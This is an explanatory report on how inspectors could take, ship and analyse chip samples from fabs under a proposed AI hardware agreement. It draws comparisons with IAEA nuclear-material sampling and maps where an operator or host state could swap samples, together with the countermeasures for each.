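# Custody and Laboratory Analysis of Chip Samples Taken from Fabs

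## What a chip sample is and what custody has to prove

Chip sampling is a proposed way to check compliance with an international agreement on AI hardware. Inspectors visit a factory that makes advanced chips, take a few samples of its products, and have a laboratory identify them. If the agreement limits which chips the factory may make, or requires every chip to have some built-in control, the laboratory's findings help show whether the factory is following the rules.

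Laboratory findings are of little use unless the sample tested is the one the inspectors picked, and unless they picked it from what the factory really makes. Custody makes this believable. Known people hold the sample continuously and document that they do, so that any change to it would show. Drug testers in sport keep custody of urine samples, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps custody of the nuclear material its inspectors collect.

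The operator is the company that runs the chip factory, or fab. The host state is the state where the fab is located, and it may help the operator deceive. The inspectorate is the body that verifies the agreement and takes the samples. No such inspectorate is known to exist for chips, so the descriptions of the factory below are based on ordinary practice in the chip industry, the descriptions of inspections on published proposals, and the analysis of who could cheat on reasoning alone.

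### From wafer to package

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The fab builds the same circuit many times on each wafer, layer by layer, and each copy is called a die. The die of a large AI accelerator can be close to the largest size that current lithography machines print in one exposure, a little over 800 square millimetres. About sixty of those fit on one wafer. Phone processors are much smaller, so hundreds fit on a wafer.

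Wafers move through the factory in groups called lots, commonly of up to 25 wafers. Each lot sits in a closed carrier called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod). Overhead vehicles take the carriers from machine to machine, and the machines open them in filtered air, so people in a modern fab rarely handle a wafer. Software routes each carrier and logs where it has been. On a leading-edge process, the trip takes months and includes many hundreds of steps.

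The order of the manufacturing steps matters to an inspector. The fab builds the transistors first, then the layers of metal wiring that connect them. Next, a test machine presses fine probes onto the contact pads of each die and records which dies work. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies, often at another site or another company's plant. Packaging mounts the die on a base with electrical connections and, for AI accelerators, usually places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic die. After a final test, the chip leaves for assembly onto boards and into servers.

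| Stage | What an inspector could hold | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway through the fab | An unfinished wafer | The transistor layout, visible under a microscope | It does not run, and later layers can still change the product |
| End of the fab | A finished wafer | Many copies of the complete circuit, still together and tied to a lot | No memory, no package, no outer enclosure |
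| After cutting | A single die | The complete circuit in a small, cheap item | Its link to a wafer rests largely on records |
| After packaging | A finished chip or device | Something a laboratory can switch on and test | More hands have touched it, and the silicon is under the package |

No sampling stage is best in every case. Designers often revise a chip by changing only its wiring layers, so two wafers that match halfway through fabrication can become different products. A sample taken at that point is therefore limited evidence of what the final chip will be. A required control might also sit in a separate processor or in a protective case around the chip, and inspectors would then need a finished device to check whether the operator installed it.

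### Why an agreement might call for samples

Much of the thinking about monitoring fabs concerns counting their output. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how an operator might under-report output or run undeclared machines. His countermeasures include instruments on the production machines, checks on purchases of manufacturing materials, and continuous monitoring of what enters and leaves the site. With these, inspectors could put an upper limit on the number of wafers leaving the fab, but they would learn much less about what is printed on them.

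Inspectors could identify some weapons from the outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could weigh the larger vehicles leaving a missile plant and sometimes x-ray them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite that precedent but concede that chips are harder, because their outward features reveal little about their function. They still think today's AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialized matrix-multiplication circuits. That is reasonable for a finished product, but the memory is added only at packaging and the matrix circuits are inside the die, so anyone checking at the fab has to look inside it.

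An operator could cheat by declaring one product and making another. Most crudely, it could run AI accelerators on a line declared for phone chips. More subtly, it could make a permitted accelerator and, beside it, a faster one in the same package. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict the design of more capable AI chips, so it would tempt operators to cheat this way.

The other way to cheat is to leave out a required feature, or to build it badly on purpose. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to confirm that a fab makes only authorized designs, and checks that new chips carry governance mechanisms built to specification. Such a mechanism might report or limit what a chip does. A chip with a deliberately weakened mechanism looks the same as a compliant one and passes the same factory tests, so this is the harder violation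 to find.

The chance that a random sample catches cheating depends on how many compromised chips the cheating requires. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that evading rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, whereas stealing a powerful model out of a controlled system might take only one. Random sampling has a reasonable chance of catching a chip from the large scheme, but almost no chance of catching the single device.

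### What custody has to prove

A laboratory finding supports a conclusion about the factory only if three claims hold together:

1. The sample came from real production.
2. The item the laboratory analysed is the item the inspector chose.
3. The result the inspectorate reports is the result the laboratory found.

The operator could pass off a compliant lot as its real production by running it for show and steering the inspectors towards it while other carriers hold the prohibited chip. It would have to recruit or fool the planners who schedule carriers, the engineers who load the masks (the patterned plates that define the circuit) and whoever prepares the production records. The host state could help by leaking the date of a visit or by sheltering a second production line that appears in no record. An inspector could also help by telling the operator beforehand which lot the team will pick.

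People can lie about who they are as well as about their goods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with chips already in data centres, mentions a defendant who posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. It proposes checking company representatives' credentials on arrival against a list submitted in advance.

Whether the laboratory receives the chosen item depends on what happens after it is chosen. Someone could replace the sample with a decoy, which is called substitution. The operator's staff have the best opportunity, since inspectors will probably not be allowed to handle a bare wafer in a clean room and must rely on the operator's equipment to unload and pack it. Next come couriers, the host state's customs officers, storeroom guards, the inspectors themselves and the people who open parcels at the laboratory.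 Someone could also mix up dies by accident, because neighbouring dies look alike to the eye and can be put in the wrong tray.

The obvious decoy is a genuine, compliant wafer or die, and the operator may have many of them. Better analysis does not protect against this, because it only confirms with more certainty that the decoy complies.

An analyst, a laboratory manager, the government that funds the laboratory, an official who summarizes the findings, or an intruder in the computer system can make the reported result wrong. Control of the physical sample helps only because it leaves something to re-examine. Beyond that, confidence in the result depends on records of the measurements and on someone else being able to repeat the work.

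A state hostile to the host could also arrange for a laboratory to find a violation that does not exist, so custody protects an honest operator as well as the inspectorate. A gap in the custody record allows a guilty operator to dispute a true finding and leaves an innocent operator unable to clear itself of a false finding.

The claim that a sample came from real production is probably the hardest of these to support. The operator controls the fab until the sample is chosen, and a seal can't show what happened before the box was closed.

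### What has been proposed

Several proposals for AI agreements mention looking at chips from a fab, mostly in a sentence or two. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could look at a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, to check that they have the correct mechanisms. It lists concealing manufacturing capability as the way to evade fab inspections, but does not discuss the possibility that an operator hands over the wrong chip.

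*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs for backdoors and then confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips match the intended design. Scher and Thiergart expect that this may take numerous tests during development, and they suggest using a small group of experts from each country, working under strong information security so that design secrets do not leak. They rightly plan for a state willing to spend billions of dollars on subverting verification.

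The paper lists custody as a separate item, in which firms document the transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. This custody is weak against an adversary because the firms under inspection keep the log. The paper also notes that basic serial numbers would not stand up to an adversary. It does not connect the random selection of chips to any procedure for getting the selected chips safely to a test.

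The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an article on chip production that would require monitoring of both logic chips and HBM from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are in declared facilities. Production would stop where monitoring is not feasible. The article has no clause on taking samples, and it leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that the drafters have not written. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly proposes tracking every new chip in scope from fabrication to installation and halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. Tracking on that scale amounts to custody over the entire output, but inspectors would still need to analyze samples to determine whether the chip inside a tracked package is the declared design.

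*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for auditing AI. The top level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, which ruins the chip being examined. Brundage and colleagues judge that level not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.

The fullest scheme is that of Aarne and Petrie, in a report that the British research funder ARIA commissioned. Their subject is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG: a "guarantee processor" on the same device as an AI chip, inside a secure enclosure, that can make checkable statements about what the chip has done and will do. For a rival state to trust such a device, it needs to know that nobody spoiled it at the factory. An international body, the main member states, or both would oversee production, with these measures among others:

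- The fab's machines accept only the agreed guarantee-processor design, as far as that is feasible, and a representative of the international body must authorize any change.
- Someone other than the manufacturer runs automated tests on every guarantee processor.
- Processors from each production line go to different testing facilities at random.
- Cameras and resident staff, for example one person from each major bloc, watch every facility, and facility staff undergo background checks.
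- Devices and components travel between facilities in highly secure tamper-evident packaging.
- A small random share of finished devices, for example one in a thousand, goes through extensive testing.
- Each customer receives a random mix of devices, so that nobody can plan to buy up a spoiled batch.

In the extensive testing, testers first check the device's behaviour and fuzz it, feeding it large amounts of irregular input to provoke faults. They then tamper with it to see whether it disables itself as it should. Finally, they image the chip in great detail and compare it with the expected design, using the most expensive imaging on only part of the sample. If one device in a thousand is sampled, a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63% chance of being caught, by one estimate.

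According to Aarne and Petrie, an attacker trying to get past these safeguards would have to compromise several pieces of manufacturing equipment while overseers watched, and add backdoors to particular batches. It would then have to rig the randomization so that those batches went to a testing facility it also controlled, and hope that the final sample missed them or that the imaging did not reveal the backdoor. They call this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips, and think that even an imperfect version of the safeguards would probably leave some other route of attack easier than this one.

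That judgement seems reasonable for the case they have in mind, though nobody has tested it. They want it tested, with intelligence agencies among the groups invited to attack the process and rewarded if they succeed. Most of the process's strength comes from the random routing. If one of five testing facilities is corrupt, it sees on average only a fifth of any bad batch, and honest testers see the rest. Permanent staff inside the fab similarly strengthen the claim that production is real, because a show lot is hard to stage in front of a resident observer from a rival bloc.

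Both advantages shrink under an agreement that allows only occasional visits. In addition, the strictest measures apply mainly to the guarantee processor, which the parties would specify together. For fabs in general, the report proposes a registry and random on-site inspections to check that no line is making unregistered AI-relevant chips, but it does not explain how an inspector would tell. It also does not specify who draws the one-in-a-thousand sample, how anyone records which device was drawn, or who holds it on the way to the test bench.

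### Adoption by late 2026

No government or treaty appears to have adopted this kind of sampling by mid-November 2026. The most relevant recent text is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partner countries signed on 15 November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect critical infrastructure. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that they will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation and security. Neither account mentions inspectors in fabs. The signatories do not include China or Taiwan, and most of the world's AI chips are made in Taiwan.

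Talks between Washington and Beijing cover other matters. VOA, citing Reuters, describes plans for the two governments to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods for testing advanced AI systems. The emergency channel that officials discussed in September was not yet working.

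## How the IAEA takes, ships and analyses a nuclear material sample

The IAEA has analysed uranium and plutonium samples in its own laboratory since the 1970s, which makes it the closest working model for chips. Its inspections, known as safeguards, check that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. In 2024, by its own count, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors measure much of the material on site and send a few grams to a laboratory when they need a more precise measurement than portable instruments can give.

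### What portable instruments miss

Each state declares how much nuclear material its plants hold, and inspectors check the declaration against their own measurements. *Revealing facts through science for nuclear verification* (Jawerth, 2016) describes three kinds of shortfall: a gross defect, where whole items are missing; a partial defect, where a large part of one item is missing; and a bias defect, where a small fraction is removed repeatedly over a long period. An inspector can find a missing drum by counting, and a half-empty one with a scale or a radiation detector. If the operator takes 0.4% of the uranium from a drum and makes up the weight with something else, the drum will pass all of these checks.

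Portable detectors measure the gamma rays or neutrons that the material gives off. They produce a result at once without anyone opening the container, but steel walls absorb part of the signal, and the reference material used for calibration limits how accurate the reading can be. Deron and Wenzel (1986) noted in *Safeguards analytical services* that suitable reference material is not always available.

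Destructive analysis avoids these problems. Chemists use up a small sample to measure how much uranium or plutonium it contains and the proportion of each isotope, the forms of an element that differ in mass. The isotope that matters for uranium is uranium-235, and its share of the uranium is called the enrichment.

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) sets out how precise each method should be under normal working conditions. The values come largely from more than 30 years of paired measurements, one by the operator and one by the inspector. They are goals for laboratories and inspectors, with no regulatory force. The table lists some of them, each as one standard deviation relative to the measured value.

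| Measurement | Where | Target uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a drum or cylinder on a platform load cell | Plant | 0.07% |
| Enrichment of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, by gamma rays through the cylinder wall | Plant | 2.7–6.7% |
| Enrichment of low-enriched fuel pellets or rods, by gamma rays | Plant | 2.2–3.2% |
| Enrichment of low-enriched pellets, with the transportable COMPUCEA system | Plant | 0.28% |
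| Uranium content of a pure compound, by chemical weighing | Laboratory | 0.07% |
| Enrichment of low-enriched uranium, by mass spectrometry | Laboratory | 0.14% |
| Plutonium content, by isotope dilution | Laboratory | 0.18–0.42% |

A measurement's total error combines a random error, which differs from one measurement to the next, and a systematic error, which pushes every measurement the same way. Taking more measurements reduces only the random part. If the random error is *r* and the systematic error is *s*, the relative error on the sum of *n* similar items is about √(*r*²/*n* + *s*²).

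A hypothetical fuel factory that handles 500 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment would process 20 tonnes of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA defines a significant quantity, roughly the amount that could matter for a weapon, as 75 kg of uranium-235, which is less than 0.4% of the factory's yearly flow. A gamma detector measuring the pellets might have a random error of 2% and a systematic error of 1%. Averaging 400 measurements would reduce the random error to 0.1%, but the systematic error would still be 1%, or 200 kg, which is large enough to hide the loss of 75 kg.

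With laboratory analysis, the systematic errors of weighing, sampling, chemistry and mass spectrometry combine to roughly 0.14%, or 28 kg. That is small enough to detect the loss, though not by a comfortable margin, because the operator's measurement errors also add uncertainty to the comparison.

### From the drum to the bottle

Suppose the items are drums of uranium oxide powder. The inspector picks some at random from the operator's list, so the operator can't know beforehand which will be checked. If 5 drums in 100 are short of material and the inspector samples 28, the chance of missing all five is about 0.72 to the fifth power, or 19%.

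The inspector first has the whole drum weighed on a load cell, an electronic scale built for heavy items. The plant's own staff then open the drum and draw samples of a few grams while the inspector watches. Deron and Wenzel call this a very sensitive part of the system, and the IAEA agrees on the procedure in advance with the operator and the state. Nuclear plants have good reasons not to let outsiders handle the material, above all radiation safety. Because the staff draw the samples, the link between the drum and the bottle depends on what one inspector saw. Before the samples leave the plant, the staff and the inspector weigh them.

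The sample size depends on the material. The IAEA recommends 10 to 20 grams of uranium oxide powder, a single fuel pellet, 5 to 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride, or two one-gram portions of plutonium oxide. The sample has to represent the whole item, which is harder when the material is uneven. Sampling adds a random error of about 0.05% for pellets, which are very uniform, 0.2% for powder, and 10% for dirty scrap, where the error is so large that the laboratory's precision makes little difference. Laboratory staff therefore train inspectors to take representative samples, and the IAEA uses other methods on material too uneven to sample.

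### Shipping

The samples travel in small barcoded containers, usually inside an outer package that the inspector has closed with an IAEA seal. The inspector starts the shipment to Austria. By 1986 the IAEA had a model procedure for these transfers, which relied on international transport rules and on the agency's privileges and immunities, the legal protections that states grant to its staff and property. Deron and Wenzel reported that the procedure sped up transfers greatly wherever the IAEA could enforce it. Enforcement matters because a state can use its customs and transport rules to delay a sample.

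Some samples can also change weight before they reach the laboratory, even without tampering, because uranium oxide powder can oxidise and uranium hexafluoride can take up moisture. The laboratory therefore weighs each sample again on arrival. This second weighing would also expose a careless substitution, although anyone with a good balance could match the weight.

Uranium hexafluoride, which enrichment plants process as a gas, is the most difficult material to ship because it reacts with moist air to form corrosive hydrogen fluoride. In the older method, staff ship the hexafluoride itself in a steel tube. Nuclear Engineering International describes a replacement, the Cristallini method, developed by the Brazilian-Argentine safeguards agency ABACC. The gas reacts with alumina pellets in a small tube, leaving up to a few hundred milligrams of uranium as a stable solid that is cheaper and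 safer to ship.

Laboratories in Europe and the Americas compared the two methods on reference materials. In some test samples the isotope ratios differed by 0.01% to 0.02%, and the analysts could not identify why. The difference is about a tenth of the target uncertainty for laboratory enrichment measurements, and the analysts judged that the method could still be used to confirm declared enrichments. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, inspectors were continuing field checks of the method in three states.

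Inspectors can also avoid shipping samples by analysing them at the plant with COMPUCEA, the transportable system in the table above. It combines X-ray and gamma measurements to find both uranium content and enrichment. Its target uncertainty for the enrichment of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride is 0.25%, far lower than that of a detector held against a cylinder. The IAEA uses it at enrichment plants and values it partly for its speed, since an inspector who finds undeclared highly enriched uranium there does not have to wait for a sample to be shipped.

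### At Seibersdorf

The IAEA sends samples to its two safeguards laboratories in Seibersdorf, a village near Vienna. The Nuclear Material Laboratory handles gram-sized samples from declared stocks, and the Environmental Sample Laboratory handles traces. A modernisation that cost about €80 million gave both laboratories new buildings by the end of 2015. The IAEA can also send samples to its Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL), which in 2025 included 26 qualified laboratories in 13 states and the European Commission.

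A bottle reaches the analysts with an anonymous barcode and a list of the measurements the IAEA wants. They do not know which country it came from (IAEA, 2012). This protects the state's confidential information and makes it harder for an analyst with a national loyalty to skew a result, because the analyst can't tell whom it would help or hurt. Someone outside the laboratory still has to hold the key that matches codes to plants, so the protection depends on that person keeping the key secret.

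Barcodes would do much less to hide the origin of a chip sample. One gram of uranium oxide looks like another, but a specialist who opens an AI accelerator will probably recognise the designer from the layout, and perhaps the fab from how it built the transistors.

The next step depends on the material. For a pure uranium compound, analysts can heat the sample until it has all turned into one oxide of known composition, weigh the oxide, and correct for impurities. For plutonium, they often use isotope dilution. They add a "spike", a precisely known amount of the same element with an unusual isotope mix, and measure the mixture in a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass. The less plutonium the sample held, the more the spike shifts its isotope ratio. Analysts check their instruments against certified reference materials.

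The IAEA then uses the laboratory's results to calculate how much uranium-235 is in the drum. Suppose the powder in the drum weighed 25 kg, and the laboratory found the sample was 88% uranium, of which 4% was uranium-235. The drum then holds 25 × 0.88 × 0.04, or 0.88 kg of uranium-235. Evaluators compare this with the declared figure and with earlier results from the same material balance area, the zone for which the operator keeps one running account.

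Small differences are normal in any large inventory, so the evaluators look for differences that are too large for the known errors to explain or that are repeatedly in the same direction. Their findings contribute to a statement to the state and a yearly report to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Seibersdorf archives samples after analysis, and in the 1980s the IAEA returned leftover material to the country of origin.

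Because of this last comparison, a lapse in custody matters less for nuclear samples than it would for chips. The conclusion does not depend on any single bottle, since each result joins a long series from the same plant, and a false sample has to match the drum's weight, the detector readings and the plant's history. There is much less evidence to check a die from a fab against. If the inspectorate analyses ten dies a year from one factory, its conclusion depends heavily on each one.

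### How many samples, and how fast

Jawerth gives an average of more than 600 nuclear material samples a year in 2016. The IAEA's 2012 figures were about 600 nuclear material samples and more than 400 swipe samples. The analytical services section of the IAEA's 2025 report gives no newer count, so the present volume may be higher or lower. About a thousand samples a year is few for a system that covers 190 states, so the IAEA uses its laboratories sparingly.

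Speed has been a problem from the start. Deron and Wenzel describe a 1985 exercise at a reprocessing plant in which the IAEA could report results within 30 days of sampling if everyone followed the model transfer procedure. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, so even that result left no room for delay. It now tracks every stage of collection, transport and analysis with performance indicators, and in 2024–25 it upgraded the software that follows the status of each sample. The IAEA's description of this work doesn't include turnaround times, so the 30 days from 1985 are a poor guide to what it achieves today.

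### Swipe samples

To look for nuclear material that a state has not declared, inspectors take environmental samples, mostly by wiping surfaces in and around a building with a cloth. Work with uranium or plutonium leaves particles that are very hard to remove completely. Weighing and analysing declared material cannot detect undeclared material. The IAEA began its environmental sampling programme in the mid-1990s.

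An IAEA inspector takes the sample personally, using a kit that the Environmental Sample Laboratory has prepared under clean conditions. The quantities of uranium or plutonium range from nanograms down to femtograms (millionths of a nanogram), so dust from an inspector's previous visit could cause a false alarm. The IAEA opened a clean room at Seibersdorf in 1995 largely for this reason, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

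On arrival, each swipe gets a code number that hides its origin. Staff screen it for gamma rays, X-ray it for uranium and plutonium, and count the alpha and beta particles it emits. The IAEA then shares the samples with laboratories in the network, where analysts use one of two methods. Bulk analysis measures the whole swipe and gives an average. Particle analysis picks out single grains, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measures the isotopes in each one. If a building handled mostly natural uranium and once held a little highly enriched uranium, bulk analysis might miss the enriched uranium, but particle analysis would find it in a few grains.

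In 2019 and 2020 IAEA inspectors visited three undeclared sites in Iran, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. In 2025 the IAEA's Director General told its board that the agency had been seeking explanations from Iran ever since. The particles proved that nuclear material had been at the sites, but not who had brought it or why.

Swapping a bottle of powder won't defeat a swipe, so an operator has to clean the site or keep the inspectors out. In 2015, the dispute at Parchin, a military site in Iran, was over who would do the swiping. Swipes have no real counterpart for chips, because residue on a machine might show which chemicals a fab has used but can't show which circuit it printed.

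### The laboratory inside the Rokkasho plant

Shipping samples is too slow for some plants. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. A large one does this continuously, so inspectors need many samples analysed quickly.

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces the IAEA's sampling practice to West Valley, New York, where the agency first inspected a commercial reprocessing plant in 1969. The inspectors took no samples of their own at first. They mostly watched the operator measure and copied down the readings. The plant's customers had more at stake, because financial settlement depended on how much material the plant recovered. Their agents began to take diluted samples and send them to independent laboratories, and the IAEA later did the same.

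At a smaller plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering its samples before analysis, so the measurements missed the plutonium in undissolved fuel particles. Inspectors thought this explained part of the gap between what reactors reported shipping and what the plant reported receiving. Ehinger and Johnson do not suggest that the operator meant to deceive. The bottle was the right one at every step, but the result was wrong because the operator had filtered the contents before they were measured. A fab could similarly alter a wafer by grinding or stripping it before handing it over.

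Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) owns the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan. Safeguards talks began in 1988, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, and a multinational forum worked on recommendations for large plants until 1992. The results included a safeguards laboratory inside one of the plant's buildings. Japan and the IAEA have run the laboratory jointly since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

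The European Commission's research centre, which already staffed laboratories at reprocessing plants in Europe, helped to set it up. CORDIS's *JRC's onsite nuclear safety labs mark 10th anniversary* says that analysts and inspectors at the European sites check samples independently of the plant operator.

Staff from Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center work alongside IAEA analysts in the laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* lists two main instruments. One passes X-rays through a sample solution and gives a quick reading, with a target uncertainty of about 0.9% for plutonium in spent fuel solution. The other, a mass spectrometer, is slower but two to three times as precise. In 2012 the laboratory was receiving about 80 samples a year, and the IAEA expected it to handle 350 if the plant ran at full capacity.

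When the laboratory is inside the plant, samples don't have to cross a border or travel by courier, but they still have to get from the tank to the laboratory. Spent fuel solution is far too radioactive to sample by hand, so machines behind shielding fill small vials, which in plants of this kind usually travel to the laboratory by pneumatic tube. The operator owns all of this equipment, and an inspector standing nearby would see very little of the process.

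Ehinger and Johnson list two relevant safeguards at Rokkasho, an "automatic sampling authentication system" and tamper-indicating enclosures. The authentication system presumably confirms that the vial in the laboratory came from the tank the inspectors meant to sample. The enclosures show whether anyone has opened them and interfered with the equipment inside. Planners also studied splitting the signal from the operator's instruments so that inspectors receive their own authenticated copy of a reading.

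Custody would be weaker if the joint laboratory had to close, because the analysis would move to a building that the operator, JNFL, controls. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* explains that shipping the samples elsewhere would be impractical because there are so many and each needs preparation. JNFL therefore agreed to let the safeguards analysis take place in its own laboratory. The plan lists authenticating the samples and the analytical procedures as a challenge, since JNFL built that laboratory for its own process control and accounting.

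A modern fab is more like Rokkasho than like the drum of powder, because the operator's machines and software move the product. An inspectorate that wanted a laboratory at a fab would need some equivalent of Rokkasho's authentication system for the wafer carriers. Rokkasho's planners had 17 years between the first talks and the opening of the laboratory, and could ask for such equipment during design. Ehinger and Johnson describe how inspectors at older plants had to fit theirs after construction. Inspectors at existing fabs would have to do the same.

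The joint staffing may be harder to copy. Japan's analysts work alongside the IAEA's, which works when the state and the agency broadly trust each other. A host state that was helping its fab cheat would gain a great deal from having its own people in the laboratory.

### A nuclear sample beside a chip sample

Nuclear and chip samples differ most in what the laboratory is looking for. Any gram of well-mixed powder from a drum carries the same information as any other, so inspectors can take several equivalent portions. A chip's information is in the arrangement of its parts, so a die cannot be divided that way. Whole dies from one wafer are nearly equivalent because the fab intends them to be copies, but defects vary from die to die, and a hostile fab could deliberately make one die different.

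Secrecy is also a bigger concern for chips. The state has already declared a fuel pellet's enrichment to the IAEA, whereas full images of a leading-edge die would be very valuable to a competitor. But the structure that makes a chip hard to divide may also make it easier to identify. Unlike a gram of uniform powder, each wafer and die has small physical irregularities that distinguish it, and an inspector might record these before the item leaves the clean room.

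| | Nuclear material sample | Chip sample |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the information | Amount and isotopes of uranium or plutonium in the material | Layout of transistors and wiring, in a fixed arrangement |
| Can it be divided evenly? | Yes for solutions, powders and pellets; poorly for scrap | Not within a die; dies from one wafer are near copies |
| Hazard in transport | Radioactive, and corrosive in the case of uranium hexafluoride | None to people; the sample itself is fragile and easy to contaminate |
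| Commercial secrecy | Usually modest for declared material, higher for enrichment and reprocessing technology | Very high, for both the designer and the fab |
| How easily could an operator supply a false sample? | Easily, with a few grams from an honest drum, but the result must fit the drum's weight, detector readings and past results | Easily, with a compliant wafer or die, and with few other measurements to contradict it; recording the item's irregularities at selection would make it harder |

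## Where an operator could swap a sample, and what a swap costs the inspector

An operator that makes both a permitted chip and a prohibited one can use its permitted wafers as good decoys. They come off the same machines, travel in the same kind of carrier, and have accurate production records. If someone replaces the prohibited wafer an inspector chose with a permitted one, the laboratory will correctly report that the wafer it received is a genuine product of the right fab and complies with the agreement.

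A compliant wafer from the same production line is the easiest decoy to supply because it needs no forging. A counterfeit would have to imitate billions of transistors well enough to pass inspection under an electron microscope, and a wafer from another company's fab would show differences in how that company builds its transistors. A fab that makes only the prohibited chip would have to make some compliant wafers specially, which could mean paying for extra masks, but that is probably a minor expense for a state-backed operator.

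An authenticity check can't catch this decoy, because the fab did make it to the declared design. Serial marks on the wafer add little, since the operator engraves them. The inspectorate needs to either keep unbroken custody of the wafer from the moment inspectors choose it or record its fingerprint, a hard-to-copy physical feature unique to that wafer, before anyone could swap it.

### The hand-overs in order

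The table rests on reasoning from how fabs ordinarily work. It covers the operator's opportunities and those of anyone who might help.

| Stage | Who has access | What a swap would achieve | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | Production planners, engineers, record keepers; host-state officials who hear of the visit | The inspector chooses among compliant wafers only | Short notice, random choice from everything on the site, resident observers, independent counts of output |
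| Between selection and possession | Clean-room staff and whoever runs the carrier transport software | A compliant wafer replaces the chosen one before an inspector has held it | A fingerprint recorded at the moment of choice; inspectors who keep the wafer in view |
| At cutting | Staff of the cutting plant, often a different company | Dies from a compliant wafer replace some or all of the true dies | Inspectors who watch the cutting and record each die's position on the wafer |
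| In storage | Guards, storeroom staff, inspectors, the host state's security services | A swap without time pressure, perhaps of the reserve sample too | Locks that need two parties to open, the inspectorate's own cameras, a reserve kept elsewhere |
| In transit | Couriers, airline staff, customs officers | A swap outside the inspectors' sight, or damage that makes the sample useless | Seals, an inspector who travels with the sample, a fingerprint check on arrival |
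| In the laboratory | Staff who open parcels, analysts, managers, the government that funds them | A swap after the custody record appears complete | Two-person handling, coded samples, blind controls, a reserve at another laboratory |

Before selection, the operator can steer inspectors towards compliant lots without touching the sample. Seals and fingerprints would then only protect a wafer that came from the wrong lots. The extreme case is a production line that inspectors don't know about. Baker found that nuclear inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in each case the weapon programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

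An operator probably has the best chance to swap a wafer after the inspector selects it but before the inspector receives it. The inspector may choose a wafer by its number on a list, and the fab's transport system then fetches its carrier. The carrier travels among many identical ones while the inspector stands behind a window or is still changing into clean-room clothes, and the operator's software identifies it when it arrives. By contrast, a fuel inspector who watches a worker open a drum sees the drum the whole time.

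The inspector can shorten this interval by having the operator bring a full carrier and then choosing one of its wafers at random. To be sure of avoiding detection, the operator would have to replace every prohibited wafer in the carrier. But the operator could still bring the wrong carrier, so this helps only if the choice of carrier is also hard to manipulate.

A sample is easier to swap once the wafer has been cut, because a die fits in a palm, while a bare 300 mm wafer is awkward to hide and easy to ruin. If the operator cuts the wafer and hands over three dies, the inspectors have only the operator's word that the dies came from that wafer. If inspectors instead take whole wafers and have them cut under their own supervision, the operator's staff lose this opportunity.

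An operator has minutes or hours to swap a sample during a visit, but has a month if the sample is stored that long awaiting an export licence. The danger is greater if the sample and its reserve are kept in the same room, because one intrusion can then remove both the evidence and the means of checking it.

An operator acting alone has few opportunities to swap a sample in transit, since the parcel has left its premises. The host state has many, because its customs officers can insist on opening the parcel and have a plausible reason to inspect advanced chips leaving the country. They can also hold it until the inspectorate gives up and takes another sample. The inspectorate would need legal protection for its shipments like the IAEA's.

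Laboratory staff are better placed to swap a sample than anyone else in the chain. Their job is to open it, so a broken seal that would be evidence of tampering in a courier's van is routine in the laboratory. They could also frame the operator for a violation by replacing a compliant die with a prohibited one.

### What unnoticed swaps do to the odds

The odds that Aarne and Petrie give for catching a compromised batch come from a short formula. Let *p* be the share of devices that testers sample and *n* the number of compromised devices. One compromised device escapes sampling with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that testers receive at least one is therefore

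1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.001, the rate Aarne and Petrie propose, and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%. In the footnote that gives the formula, they mislabel it as the probability of sampling none, which is 37%, but they then correctly use the 63% as the chance of catching the batch.

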